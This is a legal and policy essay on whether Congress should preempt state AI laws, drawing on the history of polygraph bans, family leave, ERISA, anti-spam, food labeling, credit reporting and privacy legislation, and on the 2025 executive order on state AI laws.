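The history of the polygraph is the closest to the present dispute, because it too concerns a machine used to judge workers. A polygraph records blood pressure, breathing and sweat while an examiner asks questions, and the examiner decides from the charts whether the person is lying. The recordings are usually accurate, but fear, anger or embarrassment can produce the same changes as a lie.

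Massachusetts passed *An Act prohibiting the use of lie detector tests by employers* (Massachusetts General Court, 1959), which seems to have been the first such ban in the country. By the late 1980s Americans were taking more than two million polygraph tests a year, mostly for private employers. In *Polygraph Protection Act of 1987* (1988), its report on the bill that led to the federal law, the Senate Committee on Labor and Human Resources estimated that 70 percent of the tests screened job applicants and 15 percent were random checks on employees. The other 15 percent concerned specific incidents, such as thefts, the only use for which the committee found any evidence that the test worked.

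Even a good test would have harmed many honest people. The committee cited a calculation that a test with 95 percent accuracy would wrongly label 47 people in every 1,000 as liars. The figure makes sense if 50 of the 1,000 are dishonest:

- The test correctly fails 95 percent of the 50 dishonest people, or about 47.
- It wrongly fails 5 percent of the 950 honest people, which is also about 47.

So half of the people who failed would be honest. The same arithmetic applies to any software that screens a large pool of applicants for a rare fault.

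#### What was wrong with the state laws

By 1988, most states had laws on workplace polygraph tests, but the laws varied widely. Twelve states and the District of Columbia barred most private employers from requiring or even requesting a test. Ten more states let employers request a test but not require one. Nine had no law on the subject, and the rest licensed examiners or regulated how they worked.

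The committee called this a "patchwork quilt", an image that critics of state AI laws now use to complain that differing rules cost companies too much. The senators objected that differing rules let companies escape them. One man who applied for a sales job in Maryland, where employers could not require a test, was told he would have to take one. When he refused, the company said it would assign him to a store in Virginia, where it could require one. He then took the test in Maryland, with an examiner from Virginia.

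Employers can move hiring software across a state line even more easily than a polygraph examiner, but a state can write its law to cover out-of-state use. Massachusetts's polygraph ban covers a test given anywhere if the job is in Massachusetts, and Illinois's notice rule for AI could work the same way for jobs in Illinois.

State polygraph bans also let Congress compare results across states, an example of Justice Brandeis's idea of states as laboratories. The committee found no evidence that businesses lost more to employee theft in states that had banned polygraphs than in states where testing was common. This evidence is weak, since nobody had shown the committee a careful study, but it undercut employers' prediction that a ban would cost them money.

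#### The argument for leaving it to the states

Two Republican senators wrote dissents. Dan Quayle of Indiana did not believe in the polygraph either, but thought that federal law should not supervise hiring. He asked whether banning polygraphs as unfair would also justify banning personality tests, or the personal reactions that probably decide most hiring. Strom Thurmond of South Carolina argued that the states were already regulating polygraphs. He counted 44 states with laws on their use in the workplace, somewhat more than the committee's figures imply, and 33 that had legislated since 1980.

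Thurmond's argument for state authority resembles the one that state legislators now make against AI preemption, and both cite the Tenth Amendment. But he wanted to keep Congress from adding a protection, while today's legislators want to keep it from removing theirs. Leaving decisions to the states can help or hurt workers, so it is reasonable to ask anyone who argues for it whether they would do so if Congress were proposing stronger rules.

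#### The federal act

Members of Congress had introduced almost 50 bills on private employers' use of the polygraph since the early 1970s. In November 1987 the House passed a ban that exempted two industries. The Senate bill treated tests differently depending on how well they worked. It banned polygraph screening of applicants and random testing but allowed tests after a specific loss. Business groups including the American Bankers Association and the National Restaurant Association opposed the House bill but supported the Senate one. The Senate passed its bill 69 to 27, according to a CIA memo, *Senate Passage of Polygraph Legislation* (1988).

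The *Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988* (U.S. Congress, 1988) combined the two approaches. It forbids most private employers from requiring, requesting or using lie detector tests. It exempts government employers and lets security firms and drug companies test some applicants. Other private employers may ask an employee to take a polygraph only while investigating a specific loss, and only if the employee had access to the missing property and the employer reasonably suspects the employee and puts that suspicion in writing. Workers can sue for lost wages, and employers face civil penalties of up to $10,000.

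The savings clause of the federal Employee Polygraph Protection Act preserves any state law or union contract that "prohibits lie detector tests or is more restrictive". If $5,000 disappears from a shop's safe and the owner reasonably suspects one of the two employees with a key, an owner in Texas can follow the federal procedure and ask that employee to take a polygraph, but an owner in Massachusetts cannot ask.

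*Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988* (Cross, 1989) reported that the act eliminated 85 percent of polygraph tests. That matches the committee's figures for applicant screening and random checks, so it appears to be an estimate of the share of tests the act banned, not a count of the tests that stopped. It is probably a little high, because the act exempted security and drug firms. Still, banning most uses of polygraphs went much further than anything Congress has considered for hiring software.

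### The 1959 ban and the AI interview

Massachusetts's stricter law mattered decades later for a technology that did not exist when the state passed it. The law defines a lie detector test to include any "device, mechanism, instrument or written examination" used to help detect deception or give a diagnostic opinion on someone's honesty, while the federal act covers only mechanical or electrical devices.

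Brendan Baker, the applicant who sued CVS, had sought a supply chain job in January 2021 and recorded a video interview on a platform run by HireVue, but CVS did not hire him. In his *Second Amended Class Action Complaint* (Baker, 2023), he listed questions that candidates could face, such as "What does integrity mean to you?" He alleged that HireVue sent recordings to another company's AI to analyze facial expressions and voice, then gave employers a score for each applicant. He also quoted HireVue marketing that claimed video interviews could help employers "scale" their "lie detection".

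Baker settled his individual claims in July 2024, according to Mealey's *Man, CVS Settle Claims Employment Interview Included Undisclosed AI Lie Detector* (2024), and no court decided whether the interview was a lie detector test. CVS had asked the judge to dismiss only a second claim, that its job application left out a notice about lie detectors that Massachusetts requires on every application. In *Baker v. CVS Health Corporation* (FindLaw), Judge Patti Saris let that claim proceed in February 2024, reasoning that the notice would have prompted Baker to look at the interview more critically.

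The law firm that represented Baker filed two similar suits within two months, according to Jones Day's *Lie Detector Notice Requirement Spawns Suits in Massachusetts* (2024), and many more followed. The results so far are mixed:

- **JPMorgan Chase.** In October 2025 a federal judge dismissed the claim that the bank's HireVue interviews were lie detector tests. Fisher Phillips' *When Is AI Use in Massachusetts Illegal Lie Detection?* explains that the applicant had shown only that the tool could detect lies, not that the bank used it for that purpose. The judge sent the claim about the missing notice to state court. At a hearing in July 2026 the appeals court also appeared doubtful that the tool was a lie detector, as Cullen (2026) reported in *1st Circ. Skeptical That JPMorgan AI Tool Broke Mass. Law*.
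- **Amazon.** Another federal judge let a claim proceed over a "workstyle" assessment, HR Dive reported. Amazon had told applicants that it used "mechanisms to detect suspicious test behavior and responses", including attempts to fabricate.
- **Nike, Bloomingdales, Warby Parker and Walmart.** A state judge dismissed four suits over missing notices because the applicants had suffered no tangible harm, according to New England Biz Law Update's *Job applicants can't sue over lie detector violation* (2025).

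The first two cases differ mostly in wording. Amazon described its own test as looking for fabrication, and JPMorgan's applicant could not show anything similar. Fisher Phillips therefore advises employers to document what their tools are for and to avoid vendors that advertise "honesty scoring". An employer could follow that advice without changing how the software works, so the ban may regulate advertising more than interviews. Associated Industries of Massachusetts (2024), an employers' group, argues correctly that the 1959 legislature could not have foreseen this technology, but the definition's reference to any "device" was plainly meant to cover more than the polygraph.

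Baker could bring his claim because Congress had left the state's broader definition in place. If the 1988 act had overridden broader state laws, he would have had to argue that HireVue's software was a device similar to a polygraph under the federal definition. He might have succeeded under that narrower law, because the Senate committee wanted its draft to cover devices that companies might market in the future.

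### Family leave

Massachusetts gave new mothers eight weeks of job-protected leave in 1972. California followed in 1978 with up to four months of leave for workers disabled by pregnancy, and a bank challenged that law under Title VII, arguing that it treated pregnant workers better than others. In *California Federal Savings and Loan v. Guerra* (1987), the Supreme Court upheld California's law, agreeing that Congress had meant its own rule on pregnancy to be "a floor beneath which pregnancy disability benefits may not drop".

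The states and Congress moved almost together on parental leave. The first federal bill dates from 1985. In 1987, Minnesota, Oregon and Rhode Island passed leave laws covering fathers as well as mothers, and other states followed over the next few years. President George H. W. Bush vetoed federal bills in 1990 and 1992, and President Clinton signed the Family and Medical Leave Act in February 1993. The states that acted after 1985 may have copied Congress's unfinished bill as much as Congress copied their laws. Something similar could be happening with AI, since state legislators can consult the federal drafts, and those drafts borrow state definitions.

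The Family and Medical Leave Act of 1993 gives eligible workers 12 weeks of unpaid leave a year to care for a new child or a sick relative, or to recover from their own illness. It covers employers with at least 50 employees and preserves state laws that give greater rights. California enacted the first paid family leave program in 2002, and about a dozen states now have one, including Massachusetts and New York. More than 20 years after California acted, federal law still guarantees private workers only unpaid leave, which suggests that setting a minimum does not make Congress likely to raise it.

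### Two federal laws that displaced the states

Congress has also passed some workplace laws that displace state law. The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA) sets rules for pensions and other benefits that private employers provide, and it displaces state laws that "relate to" employee benefit plans, with some exceptions such as state insurance law. Earlier versions of the bill would have displaced state law only on subjects the act itself regulated, but the negotiators who wrote the final text chose the broader phrase.

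In June 1974, less than three months before ERISA was enacted, Hawaii became the first state to require employers to provide health insurance. An oil company sued, and the federal courts held that ERISA displaced the requirement. Congress exempted Hawaii's law from ERISA in 1983, but essentially only in its 1974 form, so the state cannot make major improvements to it. No other state has been able to copy it. Maryland passed a narrower law in 2006 that would have made Walmart spend a set share of its payroll on health care, but a federal appeals court struck it down the next year.

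In return for displacing state laws, ERISA gave workers substantial protections for their pensions, including rules on how employers must fund them and federal insurance if a plan fails, but it gave them very little on health coverage. Congress did not put pressure on large employers to offer health insurance until 2010, 36 years after it had stopped the states from requiring it. This is the clearest precedent for the fear that Congress will displace state AI laws on a subject and then leave that subject mostly unregulated.

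The second case, *Gade v. National Solid Wastes Management Association* (1992), came from Illinois, which required a license to work with hazardous waste. Workers needed 40 hours of training, a written exam and a yearly refresher course, and crane operators also needed 4,000 hours of experience, according to LexPlug's *Gade v. National Solid Wastes Management Association*. Federal workplace safety rules already required training and certification for the same workers.

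The Supreme Court held, five to four, that federal law displaced the Illinois licenses. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires a state that wants its own standards on a subject covered by federal ones to submit a plan to the Labor Department, which approves it if it is at least as effective as the federal program. Illinois had not submitted one. It argued that its licenses also protected the public, but the Court held that a law with two purposes still needed approval if it directly regulated workers' safety, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Gade v. National Solid Wastes Management Ass'n* (1992). Justice Sandra Day O'Connor's main opinion relied on obstacle preemption. Four of the five justices in the majority inferred that Congress, by giving the states one way to go further than federal law, had ruled out any others.

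The immediate difference between these laws is in their wording. Each of the federal minimums has a clause protecting more generous state laws, while ERISA has a clause displacing them and the 1970 safety act protects them only if a federal department approves. Party politics does not explain why Congress treated these subjects differently, since Democrats controlled both chambers when it passed every one of these laws.

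Employers' interests help explain the wording. A company can easily pay different wages in Boston and Houston, but it usually runs a single pension plan for its whole workforce, and running 50 would be costly. Large employers and unions with members in many states both wanted uniform rules for benefits. Illinois's requirement that employers tell applicants about AI looks more like a minimum wage, because an employer can comply in Illinois alone. California's rules on safety frameworks look more like pension rules, because a developer builds its model once for the whole country. Labor history therefore offers more support for state laws on using AI at work than for state laws on building it.

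But federal law can still preempt a state law that a company can obey in one place. The Illinois licenses governed work done in Illinois, and a worker could easily have met both the state and the federal requirements. The 1970 act preempted the licenses because it had no clause protecting them.

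## Disclosure laws that Congress replaced, and those it never followed

State laws on frontier AI mostly require companies to publish and report information, so state laws on advertising email, food labels, credit reports and stolen personal data may be better precedents for them than the minimum wage. Congress has supported these disclosure laws less than it supported state workplace laws. It replaced some with weaker national rules, and adopted others while barring the states from adding to them. It has passed no general law on data breaches or consumer privacy.

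### Two strict state laws that Congress replaced

In September 2003 Governor Gray Davis of California signed SB 186, which required advertisers to get people's consent before emailing them, unless the two already had a business relationship. Consumer Reports called it a model for the country. It was due to take effect on 1 January 2004.

Before the CAN-SPAM Act, more than half the states had laws on deceptive commercial email, while Congress had considered dozens of bills and passed none, according to Law Journal Newsletters' *CAN SPAM Act* (2004). *Spam Gets Canned Federal Anti-Spam Law to Take Effect January 1* (Archie, 2003) describes marketers lobbying hard for Congress to finish a bill that would override the most disruptive parts of SB 186, California's consent law, before it took effect. President George W. Bush signed the CAN-SPAM Act on 16 December, and it took effect the day SB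 186 would have. The Senate had been working on its bill since the spring, so the California law probably affected when Congress passed a law more than whether it did.

SB 186 banned unsolicited advertising emails, while CAN-SPAM allows them until the recipient opts out. If a company had emailed one honest advertisement to a purchased list of 100,000 Californians, every message would have been illegal under SB 186, and each recipient could have sued for $1,000, up to $1 million for the whole mailing. CAN-SPAM allows the same mailing if each message is recognizable as an advertisement, gives a postal address and offers a way to opt out. Recipients have to opt out of each company's messages separately, and they cannot sue under the federal act, which only federal agencies, state attorneys general and internet providers can enforce.

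CAN-SPAM displaced state laws that regulate commercial email, except where they prohibit "falsity or deception" (Holland & Knight, 2003). The National Association of Attorneys General had opposed the bill, arguing that it had loopholes and set standards of proof that would make it hard to enforce. In 2009 a federal appeals court held that the exception protects state rules against something like fraud, but not rules against minor inaccuracies. If Congress displaced state AI laws with the same exception, California could still punish a developer for lying in a safety framework but could not require developers to publish one.

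Vermont's food labeling law was in effect for about a month. From 1 July 2016 it required a label on packaged food if genetically engineered material made up more than 0.9 percent of the weight, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Advertising and Marketing Law Alert*. On 7 July the Senate voted 63 to 30 to override it, as Morgan Lewis' *One Step Closer to a National GMO Labeling Law* (2016) reported, and the House followed a week later. President Obama signed the bill on 29 July. Vermont stopped enforcing its law on 2 August, according to the Office of the Vermont Attorney General's *GE Food Labeling Rule* (2020).

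*When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment study of how Congress handled earlier technologies, calls the federal law on labeling genetically engineered food "far weaker" than the Vermont law it replaced. Vermont required words such as "produced with genetic engineering" on the package, while the federal law lets companies choose between words, a symbol and a digital link that shoppers must scan. Vermont could fine a company up to $1,000 a day for each product. The federal law authorizes no fines or recalls and relies on the Agriculture Department to publish the results of its audits. States may have their own labeling rules only if they are identical to the federal ones.

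The federal label was also slow to arrive. Congress gave the department two years to write regulations, and the department did not make disclosure compulsory until 1 January 2022. For more than five years, the federal government barred states from requiring a label without requiring one itself. The FRONTIER Act has the same flaw on a smaller scale, because it would displace state rules on enactment and phase in its own afterward.

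Fu and Phillips-Robins take Vermont's labeling law as evidence that Congress can respond quickly when one state goes too far. But Congress was quick only if you count from when the law took effect. Vermont had enacted it in May 2014, and the House first voted to override it in July 2015. Connecticut and Maine had also passed labeling laws that would start once enough other states joined them, and about half the states had bills or ballot measures pending. The weaker federal rule was not necessarily worse, because most experts thought genetically engineered food carried no added risk, and many believed prominent labels would mislead shoppers. There is no comparable consensus that frontier models are safe.

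### Credit reports: copied and capped

Congress limited the states more when it amended the law on credit reports, the records that credit bureaus keep of how people borrow and repay. The Fair Credit Reporting Act generally displaces only state laws that conflict with it, but in 1996 Congress barred the states from adding requirements on certain subjects until the end of 2003. *Fair Credit Reporting Act* (Welborn, 2003), a Congressional Research Service report, explained that the states could legislate on all of these subjects from 1 January 2004 unless Congress acted.

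Lenders wanted the expiring bans to continue, so consumer groups could ask for something in return. The Fair and Accurate Credit Transactions Act, which became law on 4 December 2003, made the bans permanent and displaced some state laws on identity theft. It also extended nationwide some protections that a few states had pioneered. Seven states already entitled their residents to free credit reports, and Congress entitled everyone to one free report a year from each national bureau. Congress also adopted California's right to see one's credit score and its rule against shops printing full card numbers on receipts.

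Debra Bowen, a California state senator, said the trade was good news for people in states with no protection and bad news for Californians. She called it "preemption, not prevention", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Credit Reporting Act Would Null Tough State Laws*. Congress limited the loss by preserving some existing state laws. Georgia could keep its rule giving residents two free credit reports a year from each bureau, but Illinois could no longer pass the same rule.

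The cap also left gaps, since the financial industry won permanent preemption in several areas but not all, according to Consumer Reports' *The Clean Credit And Identity Theft Protection Act*, a set of model state laws. One area left open was the security freeze, which stops anyone, including a thief, from opening new credit in a person's name. California already had a freeze law, and nearly every other state passed one over the next several years. In 2018, after hackers stole the records of more than 140 million people from the credit bureau Equifax, Congress again copied the states and capped what they could do, making freezes free nationwide and barring the states from regulating them further.

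Daloz (2015), defending Vermont's food law before a House subcommittee, cited credit reporting as a field where states had tested policies that the nation later adopted. That is true, but Congress also limited what states could require in that field. The FRONTIER Act would likewise adopt the states' requirements for frameworks, audits and incident reports, then stop states from requiring more.

### A three-year moratorium that became permanent

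The credit-reporting bans were temporary when Congress first passed them. So was the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which for three years stopped states and cities from introducing taxes on internet access. The act concerns taxes, not disclosure, but it is the main precedent for a temporary freeze on state AI laws because it has the same form.

Congress extended the original three-year moratorium eight times, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Internet Tax Freedom Act* (2016). The first three extensions ran to 2003, 2007 and 2014. The other five, in 2014 and 2015, were short extensions attached to spending bills, including one of 11 days. Congress then made the ban permanent in a trade bill, which Obama signed on 24 February 2016.

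Some states had begun to tax broadband over telephone lines, arguing that it was a telecommunications service and so not covered by the ban. Congress extended the ban to it in 2004, but let states tax phone calls made over the internet. Thirteen states that had taxed internet access before the 1998 act could continue. In 2007 Congress withdrew that exemption from any state that had since dropped its tax, so those states could not bring it back. By 2016 seven of the thirteen still taxed internet access, collecting a total of $563 million a year. Their exemption ended in June 2020.

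Both temporary bans became permanent. These are only two cases, but they give reason to doubt that the three-year freeze in the June 2026 draft would have ended on time. The internet tax ban, however, was unusually easy to renew because few voters want a tax on their internet bill and Congress had no federal tax or rule to reconsider with it. Under the June draft, the developers' federal duties would have expired with the freeze, so members who wanted to keep the duties would have had something to bargain with. The credit-reporting law came from a similar bargain, and the states still lost the power to go further.

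### Data breaches: fifty laws and no general federal one

In 2002 California passed the first law requiring companies to tell people when someone has stolen their personal data. In 2005 ChoicePoint, a company that sold personal information, disclosed that criminals had obtained records on well over 100,000 people. At first it wrote only to about 35,000 Californians, the only people the law required it to tell. After officials in other states protested, ChoicePoint wrote to the rest, and many legislatures passed their own breach laws.

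The last two states to pass breach notification laws, South Dakota and Alabama, did so in the spring of 2018, according to the National Law Review's *Data Breach Laws on the Books in Every State* (2018). Dempsey's *IAPP updates its US state breach notice resource* describes the result as in effect a nationwide rule, with variations. Hawaii's law may be the narrowest. It covers a person's name combined with a Social Security number, a driver's license number or the means of accessing a financial account. If thieves took only email addresses and passwords from an online shop, the shop would have to notify its customers in California but probably not those in Hawaii.

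Congress has required notice of data breaches in particular industries, such as health care since 2009, but it has never passed a general law, though members have introduced bills since 2003. Many companies would have welcomed a single standard but did not badly need one, because a company that loses data can send much the same letter in every state without changing what it sells. Consumer advocates had little to gain once most states had acted, and state attorneys general saw a federal law mainly as a threat to their states' laws. In 2015, 47 of them asked Congress not to preempt state breach laws.

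### Consumer privacy: two bills that came close

California's legislature passed the Consumer Privacy Act in a week in June 2018 to keep a stricter measure off the November ballot. The act gave Californians the right to see the data that large businesses hold on them, have it deleted and stop its sale. Companies that had long resisted a federal privacy law began to ask for one that would override California's. Twenty states now have comprehensive privacy laws, but Congress has not passed one.

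Congress came closest to passing a broad privacy law in July 2022, when the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the American Data Privacy and Protection Act by 53 votes to 2. The bill would have limited the data companies could collect, let individuals sue after a delay, and replaced most state privacy laws, with a list of exceptions. Both votes against it came from California Democrats. Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House and also a California Democrat, concluded that the bill did not protect Californians as well as their own law did, and never brought it to a floor vote. Maria Cantwell, who chaired the Senate committee responsible for it, thought its enforcement provisions were too weak.

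In April 2024 Cantwell and the House committee's Republican chair, Cathy McMorris Rodgers, agreed on a new draft, the American Privacy Rights Act. It too offered businesses preemption of state laws and gave individuals a right to sue. This time House Republican leaders objected, mainly to the right to sue. The drafters then removed a section on discrimination by algorithms, and civil rights groups withdrew their support. In June the committee canceled its vote at the last minute. House Republicans began again in February 2025 with a working group that included no Democrats.

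Nearly everyone in these talks wanted a federal privacy law. Businesses would accept one only if it replaced state law and did not expose them to many lawsuits. Other supporters wanted individuals to be able to sue, and the Californians wanted to keep their state's law. The AI negotiations are similar, except that the dispute is over audits and emergency orders instead of lawsuits.

### Why industries go to Congress

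The lobbying over spam and privacy fits a theory that E. Donald Elliott, Bruce Ackerman and John Millian set out in *Toward a Theory of Statutory Evolution* (1985) to explain why Congress passed the first significant laws on air pollution. As DeShazo and Freeman recount it in *Timing and Form of Federal Regulation* (2007), the theory is that Congress acted partly because the car and soft coal industries asked it to. Those industries faced inconsistent and increasingly strict state laws, and they preferred a uniform federal law that would displace them. DeShazo and Freeman call this defensive preemption.

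The history of car emissions shows the steps. Fu and Phillips-Robins describe how carmakers first opposed California's limits on exhaust fumes, then argued that California was a special case that nobody else needed to copy. They called for national standards only when New York, Pennsylvania and others began considering their own rules. In 1967, after the industry had decided it could accept two standards, Congress overrode state rules on vehicle pollution but allowed California alone to seek a waiver.

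Marketers, food companies and lenders all behaved as the theory predicts, as did Microsoft and Meta when they backed the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws. The theory explains who asks Congress for a law much better than it explains whether Congress passes one. Companies have wanted a national privacy law since 2018 and a national data breach law for longer, but Congress has passed neither.

DeShazo and Freeman argue that state laws can also send the supporters of regulation to Congress, because measures in a few states leave them unsatisfied. Congress becomes more likely to act when both industry and these supporters want it to, a point they call the "regulatory sweet spot". Nutrition labels are a good example. In the late 1980s, food manufacturers feared that states would require different labels and asked for preemption, while state leaders feared weak federal rules. According to Fu and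 Phillips-Robins, the compromise was a set of tough federal rules that states could enforce but not change.

DeShazo and Freeman used their account to explain why federal climate legislation would probably soon include a cap-and-trade system, in which companies buy and sell permits to pollute. The House passed such a bill in 2009, but the Senate never voted on it, and Congress has not enacted one since. They had said they were not offering a formal predictive model, and their explanation of why both sides wanted a law may still be right. But the privacy bills failed even though both sides took part in the negotiations, and Congress overrode Vermont's law even though supporters of labels had little reason to want the federal version. Agreement between the two sides seems to help a federal law pass, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient.

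The FRONTIER Act offers developers a single rule and safety advocates stronger duties than any state has imposed. The House has taken no action on it since sending it to committee in July. One reason may be that the state laws do not cause developers enough trouble to create pressure for a federal one. Fu and Phillips-Robins think preemption makes most sense after conflicting state laws start to multiply and before they become entrenched. In September 2025 they found little conflict among state laws on AI development. California, New York and Illinois have since passed frontier laws, but those laws share most of their text, and each leaves room for developers to comply by following a federal rule. The more similar state laws are, the less an industry needs Congress to act. Frontier laws could end up like the breach laws, with similar laws in every state and no federal one.

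### Do lower-level laws build pressure or relieve it?

A new state AI law could bring a federal law closer, as supporters tend to assume, or make one less likely, if the people who most want protection get it at home and stop asking for more. Shipan and Volden (2006), in *Bottom-Up Federalism*, tested both possibilities on smoking laws, though they studied how city laws affected state legislatures, not how state laws affected Congress. They called it a snowball effect when local laws built pressure for a broader law, and a pressure valve when local laws relieved it.

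The study examined three kinds of antismoking law passed between 1975 and 2000 in all 50 states and in cities of more than 50,000 people: limits on smoking in government buildings, limits in restaurants, and bans on selling cigarettes outside their original packs. It estimated the chance that a state would adopt each kind of law in a given year, if it had not already done so, from the share of its population that city laws already covered. The estimates accounted for other influences such as lobbying, ideology and what neighboring states had done.

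On average, city laws made no detectable difference. That average concealed two opposite effects, which depended on how professional the legislature was. Here are their estimates for restaurants, with salaries in 2000 dollars:

| State legislator's salary | Yearly chance of a state law if cities cover nobody | If they cover half the population |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 percent | Near zero |
| $35,000 | 2.5 percent | 2.5 percent |
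| $70,000 | Under 2 percent | Over 16 percent |

Shipan and Volden's explanation is that full-time legislators with staff have the time to study what cities have tried and the ambition to build on it, while part-time legislators treat the matter as settled once cities have acted. On a broader index of professionalism, local laws on balance made a state law less likely in just over half the states. Local laws also made a state law more likely where health lobbies were strong, though when Shipan and Volden looked at each kind of law separately, this held clearly only for laws on cigarette sales.

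If the result carried over to Washington, state laws should make Congress more likely to act, since its members work full time and have large staffs. Yet by 2018 state breach notification laws covered the whole population, and Congress had still passed no general law. Congress differs from the state legislatures in the study, most importantly because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. The study also covers only whether the higher government acts, not whether it sets a floor or a ceiling. Some states did bar cities from going further on smoking, but too few for Shipan and Volden to analyze.

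They also suggested, without testing it, that a snowball is more likely where the lower government has limited power over the problem or where the harm crosses its borders. By that reasoning, state laws on frontier AI models would increase pressure for a federal law, because an accident with a model can hurt people in states with no law. State notice rules for hiring software would reduce that pressure, because Illinois can protect applicants for jobs in Illinois by itself. Congress has so far followed this pattern. Between June and July 2026, Obernolte and Trahan dropped the layoff notice and the other provisions on jobs from their proposal and kept the rules on frontier models.

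Congress also influences the states. The USC Bedrosian Center's *Are States the Little Engines that Could?* summarizes later work on smoking by Shipan, Volden and Pamela McCann. They found that debate in Congress made states with less professional legislatures and weaker health lobbies less likely to pass their own laws, perhaps because those states hoped Congress would deal with the matter. Waiting for Congress may therefore explain part of the fall in the number of states passing AI laws in 2026, alongside fear of federal retaliation.

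### Floors for workers, ceilings for disclosure?

The labor cases and the cases in this section suggest that Congress tends to turn state workplace laws into floors and state disclosure laws into ceilings, though there are important exceptions on both sides. This pattern would help laws on AI at work and hurt the frontier laws.

| Subject | Kind of state law | Federal result | Who pressed for the federal law |
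|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum wage, lie detectors, family leave | Workplace | Floor | Unions and reformers |
| Plant closings | Workplace disclosure | Floor | Unions |
| Chemicals in factories | Workplace disclosure | Ceiling | Chemical makers, among others |
| Employee benefits | Workplace | Ceiling | Large employers and unions |
| Chemicals released near homes | Public disclosure | Floor | Environmental groups |
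| Nutrition labels | Public disclosure | Ceiling, with strict rules | Food makers |
| Credit reports | Mostly disclosure | Ceiling, with some older state laws kept | Lenders |
| Advertising email | Consent | Ceiling, except for deception | Marketers |
| Genetically engineered food | Public disclosure | Ceiling | Food makers |
| Data breaches, consumer privacy | Disclosure and other rights | No general law | Companies and consumer groups, on different terms |

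The two rows on chemicals trace back to the same state law. In 1983 New Jersey required companies to disclose hazardous substances to their workers and to the public. Later that year the federal workplace safety agency issued its own rule on informing factory workers, which the chemical industry supported to avoid having to follow many different state rules. In 1985 a federal appeals court held that the federal rule displaced New Jersey's for those workers. After a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in December 1984, Congress passed a 1986 act requiring American plants to report their chemicals to the communities around them. That act expressly leaves state and local laws in force, so federal law displaced part of New Jersey's workplace requirements but not its public ones, the reverse of what the simple rule predicts.

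Whether a federal law let states go further is easier to predict from who sought it than from its subject. When unions or campaigners sought protection, they usually got a federal minimum that states could exceed, because they had no reason to give up what the states had already granted. When an industry sought relief from state laws, it got a federal limit that states could not exceed, or nothing. Employee benefits fit this pattern less well, since unions with members in many states also wanted uniform rules. This comparison covers only subjects prominent enough to have left a history, and a wider search might well find others that break the pattern.

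States can also push for federal standards. *A Positive Political Economic Theory of Environmental Federalization* (Johnston, 2014) argues that older, heavily developed states moving toward pollution rules gained a competitive advantage by imposing minimum standards on less developed ones. The same logic fits the minimum wage, since Massachusetts mills competed with southern mills that paid less. It doesn't fit the frontier AI laws well, because California has little to gain by binding Texas. A developer that moved from California to Texas would probably still have to follow SB 53 if it offered its models to Californians.

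On this evidence, layoff notices and safety frameworks are likely to fare differently in Congress. Labor's allies want AI layoff notices, and the June draft's version would have left the state notices in force. Developers and the White House want a law on building models, which points toward a federal ceiling on state rules. With Democrats in control of both chambers from January 2027, developers cannot expect the deal that email marketers got. Food makers accepted strict federal rules that states could enforce, and lenders accepted the extension of state protections to the whole country. A ceiling on frontier rules would probably require similar concessions from developers. If they and the Democrats cannot agree on terms, the result will be the same as with the privacy bills, where Congress passed nothing and more states wrote their own laws.

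## Whether the president can override state AI laws without Congress

A president cannot void a state law by executive order, and President Trump's Executive Order 14365 of 11 December 2025 does not try to. In the order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), he calls for a national standard worked out with Congress and directs federal officials, until one exists, to act against state AI laws he considers excessive.

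In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), a death penalty case, the Supreme Court held that a memorandum from President George W. Bush was not federal law and could not displace Texas's rules. The International Court of Justice had ruled in 2004 that the United States must review the convictions of 51 Mexican citizens because the authorities had not told them they could contact their consulate. Bush instructed state courts to comply in the memorandum, and Texas refused.

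A president can still tell officials to use powers they already have. Each measure in the order can therefore do only what the statute or constitutional rule behind it allows, and most of the measures have progressed slowly.

| Tool | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department task force to sue states | 10 January 2026 | Set up on 9 January; joined a suit against Colorado in April |
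| Commerce Department list of "onerous" state laws | 11 March 2026 | Unpublished as of 22 June |
| Notice barring listed states from leftover broadband money | 11 March 2026 | Postponed; states were still waiting on 30 September |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) statement on preemption | 11 March 2026 | Proposed on 1 July |
| Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proceeding on a disclosure standard | 90 days after the Commerce list | Could not start without the list |

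The order also asked White House advisers for a proposal to Congress, which became the recommendations of March 2026.

### The list of "onerous" laws

The Commerce Department needs little legal authority to publish a list, and listing a law would not invalidate it. But the list triggers the broadband notice and the FCC proceeding, and it would help the Justice Department choose whom to sue. The list must include laws that make AI models alter "truthful outputs" and laws that compel disclosures in violation of the First Amendment.

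The only state law the order criticizes by name is Colorado's 2024 act on algorithmic discrimination. A draft leaked in November 2025 also criticized California's SB 53, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Issues Order Pledging to Withhold BEAD Funds From States* (2025), but the final order left that out. In *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, Bullock (2025) took the deletion to mean that SB 53's inclusion on the Commerce Department's list had gone from "virtually certain" to "merely probable". In March, two House Republicans asked Commerce to list Colorado's act and New York's RAISE Act (S&P Global Market Intelligence, 2026).

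Commerce had almost certainly not published the list by 22 June, when Jung, a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom, wrote for the Washington Legal Foundation (WLF, 2026) that it had still not appeared. AI Law Wiki's *News Commerce Dept State AI Laws Assessment 2026* (2026) reports that the list came out on 11 March and named both Colorado's act and SB 53. The wiki's *News FTC AI Policy Statement 2026* (2026) also reports that the FTC issued its statement on 11 March, but the FTC (2026) announced only a proposal, in July. Both of the wiki's dates are the order's deadlines, which the wiki seems to have recorded as events.

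### The broadband money

Congress created the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program in 2021 with $42.45 billion. About $21 billion will be left after the states pay for their networks. The order tells the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that runs the program, to deny, "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law", this leftover money to states with listed laws.

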